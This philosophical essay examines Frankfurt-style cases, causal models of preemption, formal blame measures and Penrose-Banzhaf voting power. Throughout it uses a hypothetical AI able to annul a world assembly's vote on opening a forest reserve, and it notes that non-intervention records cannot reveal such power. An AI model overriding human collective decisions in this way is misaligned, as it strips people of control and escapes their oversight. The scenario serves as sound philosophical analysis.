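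Kittle (2018), in *When is an alternative possibility robust?*, would count Joe's alternative as robust on other grounds. Kittle thinks it is enough that people could knowingly have kept their options open. His example is Pete, who has to choose a meal for a charity dinner and knows of only one dish, a stuffed butternut squash. Pete could look up the full menu, but he orders the squash. Kittle says that looking at the menu was a robust alternative whatever Pete would then have chosen, because Pete would have understood that he was not yet committing himself. This is reasonable in Pete's case, but Pete could also have ordered something else, so he has a robust alternative by Pereboom's test too. The example therefore doesn't show whether postponing a choice would count for someone whom a device would then force back.

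The philosophers Palmer and Franklin point to a different alternative, based on the timing of Joe's decision. The device would take a moment to work, so if Joe had started paying attention at the instant he actually decided, it would have forced his decision slightly later. He could therefore have avoided deciding to cheat *at that instant*, and in their view he is responsible only for deciding to cheat then.

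Hunt and Shabo answer Palmer's timing objection with a gunman called Zeke, who surprises a witness in his office and stares at him for one second before deciding to shoot. If Zeke had stared for two seconds, he would still be to blame for deciding to shoot. They contrast Joe with Patsy, whose brain contains a Martian chip that is about to make her decide to set off a bomb at a crowded event. She could put on a lead-lined helmet that would delay the signal until the crowd had gone, but she doesn't. Patsy is responsible only for the timing of her decision. Palmer would have to say the same of Joe, although Joe decided to cheat for his own reasons and the Martians would have produced Patsy's decision whatever she wanted. The timing objection does show that a buffer can determine what a person decides without determining when.

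### An intervener that might change its mind

In *A Fundamental Failure of Frankfurt’s Agentic Counterfactual Intervention*, de la Torre Dwyer argues that the classic examples work only by denying the intervener any agency. Black is supposed to be a person, but Frankfurt's story gives him no room to hesitate. If Jones's choices are undetermined, Black's presumably are too. Black might take pity on Jones at the last moment or lose interest, and then Jones could decide otherwise. De la Torre Dwyer concludes that restoring Black's agency also restores Jones's alternatives.

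Frankfurt can avoid this problem because he allowed a machine or a natural force to take Black's place, and a single successful example is enough to refute the principle. The devices in Tax Evasion and Revenge don't reconsider whether to intervene. They could break down, but the philosopher can stipulate that they don't.

The objection matters more for an override that an agent actually controls. If the AI watching the world assembly could lose interest in the forest, or be persuaded to change its mind, the reserve might not have stayed closed after a vote to open it. But the delegates would have gained only a chance of getting their way, and the size of that chance would depend on the AI. This would do little to reassure someone who worries about domination, since they object largely to being subject to another party's changes of mind.

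### How early and how reliable

Suppose Black relies on a sign that correctly predicts Jones's choice 999 times in 1,000. In the remaining case, Black doesn't intervene and Jones decides the other way. The sign may be reliable enough for Black's purposes, but it doesn't remove Jones's alternative. If nothing determined the choice, Jones could have decided contrary to the sign on any of the thousand occasions. Even if the sign had been right every time, we couldn't tell from that record whether Jones was unable to decide otherwise or merely never did.

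Cain shows that a controller can sometimes guarantee an outcome using signs that leave it undetermined, however late they come. He imagines an atom that moves at random but continuously, without jumps, and a controller who wants it at a point *P* at time *t*. The controller adopts a rule that when less than 1/*n* of a second remains, the atom must be within 1/*n* of a metre of *P*. With less than a tenth of a second left it must be within ten centimetres, with less than a hundredth within one centimetre, and so on. If the atom ever breaks the rule, some time still remains, and the controller moves it to *P*. If it never breaks the rule, its distance from *P* shrinks to zero, and because it can't jump it must be at *P* at time *t*. Yet at every earlier moment its own random motion could still have taken it somewhere else.

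Kane's argument that this kind of control is impossible in principle therefore fails. But the method depends on Cain's controller being able to react in any interval, however short. A controller with a delay of a thousandth of a second could do nothing about the last thousandth of a second, during which an atom with no speed limit could end up anywhere. The method also depends on continuous motion. If Widerker is right that a decision is a simple act with no earlier stages, a mind may not draw gradually closer to a decision as the atom does to *P*.

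All these difficulties arise because Black wants to control the decision itself. Controlling only the result is much easier. The assembly's AI doesn't need to forecast the vote, because it can wait for the count and annul the result, provided that it acts before the first diggers reach the forest. A machine that could detect intentions would be an intermediate case, since it could let people decide and then stop them from acting on their decisions.

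An AI that wanted to prevent even a vote to open the reserve could copy Pereboom's neuroscientist. If the assembly's rules allow no vote without a motion, the AI only needs to watch the order paper and act when someone proposes one. It would have to act against some motions that were going to fail anyway. But if nobody proposed a motion, the AI would never act, and the delegates would still have had no chance to vote for opening the reserve.

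## The frightened rescuer: whether mere presence changes what a person can do

Frankfurt's argument compares Jones when Black is watching him with Jones when nobody is. Since Black does nothing, Frankfurt judges Jones the same way in both situations. The philosopher Neil Levy objected to this step in The Journal of Philosophy (2008). He argued that a device can change what people are able to do even if nobody switches it on, and his main example is a device that helps.

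Cova's *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual* retells the story of Jillian, who is walking along a beach when she sees a child drowning. She swims well but has a pathological fear of deep water, which would make her panic and fail if she attempted the rescue without help. She underestimates this fear and thinks she could save the child. Unknown to her, a kindly neurosurgeon has put a chip in her brain. If she decided to save the child, he would use it to dampen her fear, and she would succeed. She doesn't try, and the child drowns.

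Levy thinks Jillian is responsible for the child's death, because she could have prevented it. Without the chip she might deserve blame for not trying, but not for the death. His argument runs as follows:

1. With the chip, Jillian is responsible for failing to save the child. Without it, she would not be.
2. The best explanation is that the chip gives her a capacity she needs in order to be responsible, the capacity to save the child.
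3. The neurosurgeon never uses the chip, so an idle intervener can give someone such a capacity.
4. If idle interveners can give people these capacities, we have no good reason to assume that they can't take them away.
5. Black may therefore have deprived Jones of something that responsibility requires, such as the capacity to weigh reasons and respond to them.
6. So we can't infer that Jones is responsible when Black is watching from the fact that he would be responsible if Black were absent.

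In *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers*, Levy calls a helper like the neurosurgeon a Frankfurt enabler; Black would be a Frankfurt disabler. Levy suspects that people ignore Black because they wrongly assume that a person's mind and its capacities lie entirely inside the skull.

He doesn't show that Black takes anything away from Jones. He claims only that Frankfurt had to rule this out and didn't.

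### Responsible for what?

Frankfurt's argument depends on the idea that a circumstance makes no difference to responsibility if it played no part in bringing about the act. In *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention*, Fischer (2012) defends a version of this idea against several apparent counterexamples. He doesn't discuss Levy, but one of the examples closely resembles Jillian's case. John sees a child struggling in the sea and can't be bothered to help. In one version he could easily have saved the child, while in the other, sharks he doesn't know about would have eaten him on the way. The sharks have no effect on what John does, yet he seems responsible for failing to save the child only if there are no sharks.

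The philosopher Carolina Sartorio offers a similar example about a runaway train. A man is tied to the track, and the person at the switch wants him to die. That person has reason to believe that a piece of the main track is missing and that the train will derail before it reaches the man, so he diverts it onto a side track that rejoins the main line beyond the gap. The train kills the man. If the track was broken, the person at the switch is responsible for the death. If somebody had already repaired it, the man would have died anyway, and Sartorio thinks the person at the switch is responsible only for acting with a bad intention.

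Fischer replies that such facts can affect how much people are responsible, or what they are responsible for, but not whether they are responsible at all. John is responsible for deciding not to help, with or without the sharks. Fischer therefore restricts the principle to the claim that a fact which plays no part in explaining what someone did has no bearing on whether that person is at least somewhat responsible for something in the situation. The restricted principle also fits Jillian's case. She is responsible for not trying, with or without the chip, and the chip makes her responsible for the failed rescue as well.

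The restricted principle proves less than the original, though. If Jones had no alternative to anything he did or thought, his being responsible for anything would be enough to refute the principle of alternative possibilities. But most of the examples leave the person some alternative. Fischer's restricted principle would hold even if Joe, the tax cheat, were responsible only for his inattention, but Pereboom's argument requires Joe to be responsible for deciding to cheat.

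Fischer also uses an idle intervener to answer a worry about chance. In his example, Black tosses a fair coin just before Jones decides to vote for Obama. If it lands heads, Black will leave him alone, and if it lands tails, Black will make him vote for Romney. The coin lands heads, so Black does nothing. Jones's earlier state of mind didn't guarantee his vote, but his own thinking led to it exactly as it would have without the coin. Fischer concludes that people can control a choice that their earlier state of mind didn't guarantee. On this view, an override set to trigger at random leaves people as responsible as one set to trigger on an unwanted choice, provided neither acts.

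### The direct and the indirect argument

Cova thinks Frankfurt's conclusion survives even if Levy is right about idle interveners. Cova calls Frankfurt's own argument indirect because it applies a judgment about Jones on his own to Jones with Black watching. The direct argument uses only the case with Black there. Its premises are that Jones is responsible in that case and that he could not have done otherwise, and its conclusion is that the principle of alternative possibilities is false.

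Levy's objection applies to the comparison, which the direct argument doesn't rely on. If Black's presence makes no difference to Jones, the indirect argument works. If his presence takes away some ability and Jones still seems responsible, the direct argument shows that responsibility didn't require that ability.

The direct argument works only if people can see that Jones is responsible without first imagining him on his own. Cova tested this with a story that Miller and Feltz had used. A security guard decides to steal a car at midnight, but if he hadn't, a device in his brain would have made him decide to steal it at that moment. Of the 200 people given the story, 179 agreed that the guard could not have avoided the theft, and 163 of those (91%) held him responsible. When Cova asked whether they had compared the story with one in which the man behind the device was absent, 82 said they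 had and 97 said they hadn't. In the first group, 94% held the guard responsible, compared with 89% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Most people who held the guard responsible explained that he had made a decision or had acted on his own. Hardly anyone said that he would have done the same without the device. This is some evidence that the judgment doesn't depend on a comparison with that case, but the story twice describes the guard as deciding "on his own", so it isn't surprising that readers repeated it.

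Levy replied that such judgments must have a source. According to Cova and Naar's *Do intuitions about Frankfurt-style cases rest on an internalist prejudice?*, his point is that people may judge Jones responsible because they assume that his capacities are all inside his head, which could mislead them whether or not they make a comparison. A survey can't answer that objection, because it only counts the judgments that Levy distrusts. But Levy relies on a similar judgment when he says that the chip makes Jillian responsible. Cova points out that her story is about as strange as Jones's, so it is hard to distrust one judgment and accept the other.

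Cova and Naar also deny that people's judgments about the two stories conflict. Levy asks whether Jillian is responsible for *failing* to save the child, but in the Frankfurt cases he asks whether someone is responsible for *voting* a certain way. A fair comparison would ask about a failure in both. Suppose that Jillian has no phobia and simply chooses not to help. She is responsible for failing to save the child. But if a device would have stopped her from deciding to help, Cova and Naar think she is no longer responsible for that failure, since she couldn't have saved the child. On their view, a device that never intervenes can therefore remove responsibility for an omission, just as a helper who never intervenes can add it.

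Saying that someone failed to do something normally implies that they could have done it, which is why we don't say that a man with no spacecraft is failing to go to the moon. But saying that someone performed an act, such as voting Republican, doesn't imply that they could have done otherwise.

This seems right, and it preserves much of Levy's point, because it means that an idle intervener can change what people are to blame for not doing. By the same reasoning, nobody could blame the world assembly's delegates for failing to open the reserve.

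### An intervener who has gone to bed

The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin disagrees with both Frankfurt and Levy. She thinks responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, and that Black doesn't take this ability away from Jones.

The "new dispositionalists", as Cohen calls them in *Leeway Compatibilism and Frankfurt-Style Cases*, hold that abilities are dispositions or behave much like them. Fragility, for example, is a disposition to break when struck. Suppose a guard stands beside a fragile glass, ready to block any blow. The glass wouldn't break if someone swung at it, but it is still fragile, because the guard hasn't changed the glass. Similarly, Jones could keep his ability to choose differently while Black stands by, ready to intervene.

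Vihvelin, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, divides interveners according to when they would act. She later named the two kinds Bodyguards and Preemptors. A Bodyguard waits until a person begins to choose or do the wrong thing, as Locke's locked door stops the man only if he tries to leave. A Preemptor acts on an earlier sign, before the person has begun to choose. A Bodyguard can't prevent the first wrong move, because that move triggers it. Vihvelin concludes that Bodyguards take away freedom of action but not freedom of will, so they can't refute the principle of alternative possibilities. The assembly's AI is a Bodyguard that would act even later, after the delegates finish voting.

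Vihvelin thinks preemptors also leave people able to choose otherwise, though they look more threatening. She imagines betting on an evening coin toss. She always bets heads, and her friend Black can tell that morning how the coin will land if he doesn't interfere. If it would land tails, he fixes the toss, perhaps by putting a magnet under the table; otherwise he does nothing. Either way, he has finished by noon.

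On one occasion Black does nothing and the coin lands heads. Vihvelin says she won fairly, since the coin had an even chance of landing tails and nobody interfered with it. Her opponent will never win while Black keeps his powers, but it doesn't follow that the coin *couldn't* have landed tails that evening. Likewise, whenever Black leaves Jones alone, Jones could have chosen differently, although he never will. Vihvelin compares Black to a government that could throw her in jail but hasn't, and says she remains free to do as she likes, though republican theorists would call the government's power over her domination.

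Kittle (2014), in *Vihvelin and Fischer on ‘pre-decisional’ intervention*, argues that the coin could not have landed tails. The story allows only two possibilities. Either the coin was going to land heads without Black's help, or it was going to land tails and he would have made it land heads.

Vihvelin objects to this way of reasoning, which imagines a different past to work out what would happen later. You could argue in the same way that Sara, a cautious woman, wouldn't get hurt if she jumped off a roof, since she would jump only if she were wearing a parachute. Kittle replies that the argument about Sara fails because it switches between a situation in which she has a parachute and one in which she doesn't, while the argument about Black describes a single situation throughout. Kittle also thinks the phrase "counterfactual intervener" makes Black sound more harmless than he is, because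 Black is as real as Jones and only his intervention is hypothetical.

The two philosophers disagree partly about what to keep fixed. Vihvelin keeps fixed that Black did nothing that morning and asks how an ordinary coin could have landed, while Kittle keeps fixed that Black is always right and always ready to act. Vihvelin's approach may be better for deciding whether the loser should get his money back. But whether to play again depends on Black's powers, and Vihvelin agrees that it would be crazy to go on betting. Even if her opponent can win in her sense, that does him very little good, because Black would never let it happen.

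### Ability and opportunity

A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racket and a ball can serve. If she were miles from the nearest court with no racket, she would still be able to serve in the sense that she has the skill, but she couldn't do it there and then. Cova and Naar use this example, from the philosopher Maier, to distinguish a general ability from a specific one, which includes the opportunity to use the skill here and now. Vihvelin similarly distinguishes "narrow" and "wide" abilities.

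The glass beside the guard keeps only a general disposition to break, and Cohen argues that Vihvelin needs more than this. He imagines a gunman who will kill a bystander unless the champion swimmer Michael Phelps immediately swims 200 metres of butterfly. Phelps can be responsible for not doing it if he is in a pool, but not if he is in a dry part of the Grand Canyon, although he is just as good a swimmer there. So if responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, it must also require the opportunity. Whittle's *Dispositional Abilities* (2010) had already made a similar objection to Vihvelin's earlier work.

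Cohen then uses an idle helper much like Levy's to argue that Black leaves Jones no such opportunity. Julie is standing on a cliff, and an injured camper on the other side of a gap too wide to jump needs her help. She knows that Black is monitoring her brain from hundreds of miles away. If he saw a sign that she was about to decide to step towards the camper, he would make a bridge appear. She walks away because helping would make her late for a concert.

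Julie could have helped, but only because of what Black would have done if the sign had appeared. Cohen says we must then also count what Black would have done to Jones, which means Jones had no opportunity to choose differently. Vihvelin could reply that idle interveners only ever add opportunities. But if the bridge had already been there and Black would have removed it at the same sign, Julie would have been unable to help.

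Much of the dispute comes from treating ability and opportunity as the same thing. Levy is right that an idle device can change what people can do, but the chip gives Jillian only an opportunity. She could already swim and respond to reasons. Cova and Naar point out that if she had no chip, left the child and then robbed an old lady further along the beach, her phobia would not excuse the robbery. Black likewise leaves Jones's general capacity to respond to reasons intact, and guidance control depends on that capacity. Vihvelin is right that Jones keeps a general ability to choose otherwise, while Kittle and Cohen seem right that he has no opportunity to use it. This does not settle whether people need an opportunity to do otherwise to be responsible for an *act*.

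An intervener that stays long enough may affect general abilities too. Cova and Naar imagine Mary, who can't swim. Her fairy godmother gives her a potion that would let her swim expertly for an hour, but only on the day it was made. Mary doesn't drink it, and Cova and Naar doubt that she had the general ability to swim that day. In a second version, the godmother gives her a necklace that would have the same effect whenever she decided to swim. Mary hates water and never goes in, but she wears the necklace everywhere. They think we would probably say that she can swim, because the necklace has become part of her usual circumstances.

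They allow that a blocker who accompanied someone for life might take away a general ability, but Black is there for only one decision. The assembly's AI could be there for one vote or permanently. Suppose it were permanent and would annul any vote to open a forest. The delegates could still weigh the reasons and vote as they liked, but it would be hard to say that the assembly had even a general ability to open forests.

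## The poisoner with a backup: who caused the outcome

Even if a permanent AI left the assembly unable to open forests, the delegates' vote might still have caused this one to stay wild. Whether it did depends on what counts as a cause, a question computer scientists and philosophers have studied with small mathematical models. One of their test cases is a variant of Frankfurt's story.

Jones poisons Smith, who dies. Jones doesn't know that Black is watching. Black also wants Smith dead and has a backup plan in case Jones decides against the poison, which is to hand him a gun and manipulate him into using it on Smith. Black's plans always succeed. The philosopher Sander Beckers analyses this case in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*. He took it from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), by the computer scientist Halpern and the cognitive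 scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner. In Frankfurt's original case, Black guarantees what Jones decides, but here he guarantees only that Smith dies, and Jones can refrain from poisoning him.

### A model with three variables

A causal model is a list of variables with equations showing how each depends on the others. This case needs three, each equal to 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it doesn't:

- J: Jones poisons Smith.
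- B: the backup runs, meaning that Black manipulates Jones and Jones shoots.
- D: Smith dies.

Jones's choice sets J. The other two variables have equations:

B = 1 − J

D = max(J, B)

The first equation means that the backup runs exactly when Jones doesn't use the poison. The second means that Smith dies if at least one of J and B is 1. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, you set its value by hand, ignore its equation and recalculate whatever depends on it.

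Lawyers often use the *but-for test*, by which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the act. In the actual case, J = 1, so B = 0 and D = 1. If J were 0, B would be 1 − 0 = 1 and D would be max(0, 1) = 1. Smith would still die, so by this test the poisoning didn't cause his death. Black didn't cause it either, since he did nothing. The test therefore implies that nobody's act caused Smith's death, even though he died of poison.

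Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a definition that avoids this result. It allows you to hold other variables at their actual values while you change the suspected cause. Black stayed idle, so you can hold B at 0 and set J to 0. D is then max(0, 0) = 0 and Smith lives, so the poisoning counts as a cause.

| | J | B | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
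| Jones holds back and Black follows his plan | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Jones holds back and B stays at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The case in the last row could never occur while Black kept to his plan. It serves to separate the poison's effect from what Black would have done.

Black's case is one of early preemption, because the backup never starts. In late preemption, the backup starts but arrives too late. Beckers describes two assassins who both fire. The first assassin's bullet is faster and kills the victim, who collapses, so the second bullet misses. If we hold that miss fixed and remove the first shot, the victim lives, so the first assassin is a cause. Without the restriction to actual values, we could also suppose that the first bullet had missed. The victim's death would then depend on the second shot, and the second assassin would count as a cause too.

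### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a definition that doesn't involve holding anything fixed. On his view, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). There must be a set of actual facts that guarantees the outcome whatever else is true, and that would not guarantee it without the cause. J = 1 guarantees D = 1 whatever the value of B. Without J = 1 the set is empty, and an empty set doesn't guarantee D = 1, because Smith lives if J and B are both 0. So the poisoning is a cause. Black's inaction isn't a cause, because J = 1 is sufficient without it.

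This definition has a problem if Jones holds back. His refusal guarantees that the backup runs, and the backup guarantees that Smith dies. Wright thought causation passes along such chains, which would mean Jones caused Smith's death by refusing to poison him. In the same way, the delegates could have caused the reserve to stay wild by voting to open it, since their vote would have triggered the AI.

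Beckers calls the equivalent result for his assassins absurd and adds a condition to rule it out. A choice causes an outcome only if the opposite choice would not lead to that outcome by the same route, or by that route with steps left out. Refusing leads to Smith's death through Black, and poisoning leads there by the same route without that middle step, so the refusal is not a cause. The actual poisoning is still a cause, because refusing would have led to the death only by the longer route.

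Halpern and Pearl's definition also gives the right answer about the refusal, but Beckers objects to it because of a different case. A man loads a gunman's weapon, and the gunman never fires. A second gunman, who was waiting to see whether the first would shoot, then kills the prisoner. If the first gunman had pulled the trigger on an empty weapon, the second would have held his fire and the prisoner would have lived. The definition therefore counts loading the unused gun as part of a cause of the death. Beckers finds this unacceptable, and it is especially awkward for anyone trying to say what an unused backup contributes.

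Under each definition, Jones caused Smith's death, but whether Black did too can depend on what the variables represent. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, by Braham and Van Hees, uses game theory, with variables that stand for strategies instead of acts. Black's strategy was to have Smith shot unless Jones poisoned him. If S = 1 means that Black has this strategy, then D = max(J, S), and S was 1 all along. J = 1 and S = 1 each guarantee the death, so both men count as causes.

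Beckers replies that causes are events, omissions or properties of events, and a conditional plan is none of these. This is persuasive in Smith's case, since no part of Black's plan reached him. According to the philosopher Swenson, Fischer distinguishes factors that bring an event about from factors that only make it inevitable. Black's plan made Smith's death inevitable without bringing it about, and the AI's policy did the same for the wild forest.

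### What Jones believed about Black

Causing a bad outcome isn't enough to make someone responsible for it. In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, van Inwagen (2025) imagines that Henry comes back from West Africa carrying an unknown virus that is harmless to people but kills van Inwagen's cat. Nobody would say the death was Henry's fault. Formal definitions of responsibility therefore add a condition about what the person believed.

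Suppose Jones is sure that the poison works, and let *p* be how likely he thinks Smith is to die if he holds back. By poisoning Smith, Jones raises the chance of death from *p* to 1, an increase of 1 − *p*. He also raises the chance that he *causes* the death from 0 to 1, however likely he thinks Black is to step in.

Under Braham and Van Hees's condition, as Beckers restates it, Jones is responsible only if he believed some other act was less likely to cause the death. Holding back was less likely to cause it, so he is responsible whether or not he knew about Black. This result depends on counting only direct causes. If indirect causes counted too, as Wright thought, a Jones who was certain that Black would intervene if he held back would expect to cause the death either way, and the condition would excuse him.

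Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner look instead at the chance of the death itself. Leaving costs aside, their degree of blameworthiness is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability Jones assigns to Black succeeding. If Jones suspects nothing, *p* is 0 and his blame is the full 1. If he thinks Black has a 90% chance of succeeding, his blame falls to 0.1. If he is certain that Black would succeed, his blame is 0, even though he intends to kill Smith.

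They also reduce blame when the better act would have cost more. Their example is Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. If the better act costs *c* more, they multiply the blame by (*N* − *c*)/*N*, where *N* is larger than the cost of any available act. The person judging chooses *N*, and a larger *N* makes the cost matter less.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defend a verdict of zero blame with a more realistic case. Jones votes for Smith in an election, and the army will declare Smith the winner if he loses. If the army is certain to succeed, they think it reasonable to say that Jones has no blame for the result. But they add that nobody could really be certain of this, so some blame would remain. The assembly's case is similar, except that in its simplest version the delegates don't know about the AI. Judged by their own beliefs, they would be as responsible as if it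 didn't exist.

The choice of whose beliefs to use therefore matters a great deal. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow a judge to replace a person's actual beliefs with the ones the person should have had. They mention a doctor who prescribes a dangerous drug because he was too lazy to read the warnings. That seems fair to the patient. But someone who judged the ignorant Jones by the true probabilities would set *p* to 1 and excuse him completely because of a man Jones had never heard of.

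Beckers thinks that even a known backup shouldn't excuse Jones. Suppose that ten highly trained marksmen execute a prisoner, each certain that the others will fire. None of them changes the chance of death, so on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition none is responsible, which Beckers finds unacceptable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do suggest treating a group as a single agent. They apply this to fishermen who destroy a fishery together. As a group, the fishermen could have saved the stock, so together they are almost fully to blame. The marksmen could likewise have spared the prisoner by all refusing to fire. But this remedy doesn't work for the assembly, because even a unanimous vote to open the reserve would have failed.

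Considering only the chance of causing an outcome doesn't work either. Beckers imagines a bomb that will explode if either of two switches is on. An assassin at the second switch thinks there is a 60% chance that someone will turn on the first. If he turns on his own, the bomb is certain to explode, but he will have caused the explosion only if the first switch stays off, a 40% chance. If he leaves his off, the bomb is wired so that he will count as a cause whenever the first switch sets it off, a 60% chance. He turns his switch on, the first stays off, and the bomb explodes. Turning on his switch made the explosion more likely but lowered his chance of causing it from 60% to 40%, so Braham and Van Hees's condition would excuse him.

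Beckers therefore combines the two. People who cause an outcome are responsible if they believed another act would have made it less likely, or would have left it equally likely but been less likely to *cause* it. A Jones who is certain of Black is responsible under the second condition. Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which for Jones is (1 − *p*) + α, where α is the weight given to causing the death as such. A Jones who suspects nothing scores 1 + α, and one who is certain of Black scores α. If α were 0, the score would match Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blame, costs aside. Beckers doesn't say how large α should be, so under his definition the informed Jones is responsible, but we can't tell how much less responsible he is than the ignorant one.

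None of these belief conditions takes account of Jones's motive. In *The Inevitable*, Fischer and Ravizza (1992) hold that people are not responsible for a consequence if they bring it about solely because they believe they can't prevent it, a condition similar to Frankfurt's final principle about acts. An informed Jones who poisons Smith out of hatred is still responsible for the death. A delegate might have liked to open the reserve, but vote to keep it wild only because she thinks it will stay wild whatever she does. In that case, she is not responsible for its staying wild.

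### Blame for the poisoning and blame for the death

If people are responsible for a consequence only when they could have prevented it, Jones is not responsible for the death, whatever he knew. Van Inwagen has defended a version of this rule, which Fischer (1998), in *Moral Responsibility and the Metaphysics of Free Will*, calls the principle of possible prevention. In van Inwagen's example, Gunnar shoots and kills Ridley, and Cosser was ready to make Gunnar go through with it if he changed his mind. Gunnar could not have prevented Ridley's children from becoming orphans, so by this principle he is not responsible for the fact that they are orphans. Similarly, Jones might be responsible for poisoning Smith but not for the fact that Smith is dead.

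In 2025 van Inwagen argued that people are responsible for the consequences of their acts more than for the acts themselves. If you promise to feed his cat and let it starve, he will say it's your fault that the cat is dead, and is unlikely to say it's your fault that you didn't feed it. If he is right, excusing Jones for Smith's death means excusing him for most of what people would want to blame him for.

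Van Inwagen's newer argument, however, leaves room for blaming Jones for Smith's death. Like Lockie's argument about Joe's taxes, it relies on the maxim that "ought" implies "can", so a bad outcome is your fault only if you were able to act differently. Jones meets this requirement because he was able not to poison Smith, and the delegates meet it because they could have voted the other way. Jones still fails the stricter requirement in the principle of possible prevention.

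Fischer attacks the stricter principle with a case in which both causes operate. Sam and Jack, who have never heard of each other, shoot the mayor at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. Neither could have stopped the other. The principle implies that neither Sam nor Jack is responsible for the fact that the mayor is dead, so nobody is, which Fischer finds very implausible. If Sam is responsible when a second bullet actually hits the mayor, he should surely also be responsible when the second cause is only a backup that is never used.

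The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. It seems wrong to say that nobody is responsible for a murder that two assassins committed. If the only backup were a landslide that would have buried the mayor a minute later, it would be less strange to say that nobody was responsible for his being dead by evening. Fischer partly answers this by separating the fact that the mayor was killed from the fact that he *had* to be killed one way or another. He holds Sam responsible only for the first, and suggests that people accept van Inwagen's principle because they confuse the two.

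Fischer doesn't think people are responsible for every inevitable outcome they contribute to. Fischer and Ravizza describe Joan, who knows that a missile is about to hit Washington. She can't stop it, but she deflects it towards a less populous part of the city. She may be responsible for which part it hits, but not for the fact that it hits Washington. They distinguish her from Jones with a two-part test. The person's way of deciding must respond to reasons, and the outcome must depend on what the person does, assuming that anything that didn't actually set off the outcome stays idle. Without the poison, and with Black idle, Smith would have lived. But the missile was already in the air, so the test doesn't treat it as idle, and Washington would have been hit whatever Joan did.

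The second part treats responsibility as Halpern and Pearl's definition treats causation, by holding the backup at its actual value. Its verdicts therefore depend heavily on whether the obstacle has already acted. Van Inwagen imagines a man who should take serum upriver to a village with plague, but who gets drunk and misses the only boat. The boat then hits a rock and sinks. Fischer agrees that this man isn't responsible for the villagers' not getting the serum. But suppose the boat arrived safely, and a saboteur would have sunk it if the man had been on board. If the sabotage counts as an idle backup, the test makes him responsible, though he was no more able to get the serum to the village than before. Swenson raises a related problem about sharks that would have eaten a would-be rescuer, and argues that defenders of Frankfurt's examples can't plausibly explain why the sharks should excuse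 someone when Black doesn't, since neither actually intervenes.

### Causing an outcome without affecting it

Putting the first equation of Jones's model into the second gives D = max(J, 1 − J), which equals 1 whether J is 0 or 1. The same equations describe the assembly if J is the vote to keep the reserve wild, B is the AI's annulment of a contrary vote and D is the reserve's staying wild. The vote caused the reserve to stay wild by every definition here except the but-for test, even though no vote could have changed the outcome.

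If the AI would succeed with probability *p*, voting to keep the reserve wild raises the chance that it stays wild by 1 − *p*. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner base blame on this same quantity, the difference a person could expect to make, so their informed Jones gets no blame for a death he caused.

The definitions that make Jones a cause use B's actual value, which is 0, but the difference a vote makes depends on B's equation. If engineers disabled the AI for good, B would be 0 however the delegates voted, and D would equal J, so the vote would decide the forest's future. As long as the delegates kept voting for a wild forest, an observer would see the same values of J, B and D before and after the AI was disabled. A farmer assigning blame for the last vote can therefore treat the AI as idle. If he is deciding whether to campaign for new delegates, he has to take account of what the AI would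 do, because while it works, the forest would stay wild even if he won every seat.

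## A vote that an AI could reverse: decisiveness and luck

The farmer's campaign is hopeless while the AI works, but a weaker override might leave him some chance. Political scientists have a standard way to measure how much influence a voting rule gives each voter, and it works just as well for rules that include an AI.

Writers on voting often confuse being pivotal with being decisive. A voter is *pivotal* if changing their vote would change the outcome, given how everyone else votes. A person or group is *decisive* if their choice settles the outcome whatever everyone else does. In a 3–2 vote, each of the three voters in the majority is pivotal, but they are decisive only as a group.

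The Penrose-Banzhaf measure of a voter's power is the share of all possible combinations of votes in which that voter is pivotal. Lionel Penrose published it in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in the 1960s. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2021) explains that this share is also the voter's chance of being pivotal if people vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way. Real voters don't behave like that, but the assumption keeps their preferences out of the calculation, so the result depends only on the voting rule.

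### Five voters and three rules

Suppose Ann and four other people decide by majority whether to keep a forest wild (A) or open it (B). The other four can vote in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways, and Ann is pivotal only if they split two to two. There are six ways to choose which two vote for A, so Ann's power is 6/16, or 0.375. Each of the others has the same power.

Now an AI can block B but not A, so the forest opens only if at least three people vote for B and the AI allows it. The other four people and the AI can decide in 32 ways. Ann is pivotal when the other four split evenly and the AI allows B, which happens in 6 of those 32 ways, or 0.1875. The AI is pivotal whenever most people vote for B, which happens in 16 of the 32 ways the five can vote, or 0.5.

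If the AI may impose either result, the outcome is always whatever the AI chooses. No person is ever pivotal, so each person scores 0 and the AI scores 1.

### Ten votes without an intervention

Suppose the five people vote ten times under each of these rules, and the AI happens to prefer the majority's choice every time. The majority then gets its way every time under all three rules. Someone reading the minutes could not tell whether the AI had no power, a veto over one option or complete control. The Penrose-Banzhaf scores differ because they are calculated from the rules, which the minutes don't contain.

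Ten votes without an intervention are evidence against some kinds of AI control. If the AI's preferences were unrelated to the people's and equally likely to go either way, an AI with complete control would agree with the majority in half the votes, and the chance of it agreeing ten times in a row would be about one in a thousand. An AI that could only block B would have reason to step in a quarter of the time, so it would have about a 6% chance of going ten votes without intervening. The record would therefore count heavily against a powerful AI with unrelated preferences. But it would not count against a powerful AI that wanted roughly what people want, one that cared only about a question nobody had raised yet, or one that voters had learned to obey in advance. This is why no number of votes without an intervention can prove that the AI lacks the power to reverse one.

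An AI that always agrees with the majority differs from one that is bound to follow it. Suppose Ann is on the winning side of a 3–2 vote for A, which the AI also prefers. If she switched to B, an AI bound to follow the majority would open the forest, while an AI that merely agreed with the original majority would keep it closed. Like a clerk who announces the count, the bound AI has no choice of its own to make, so each voter still has a power of 0.375.

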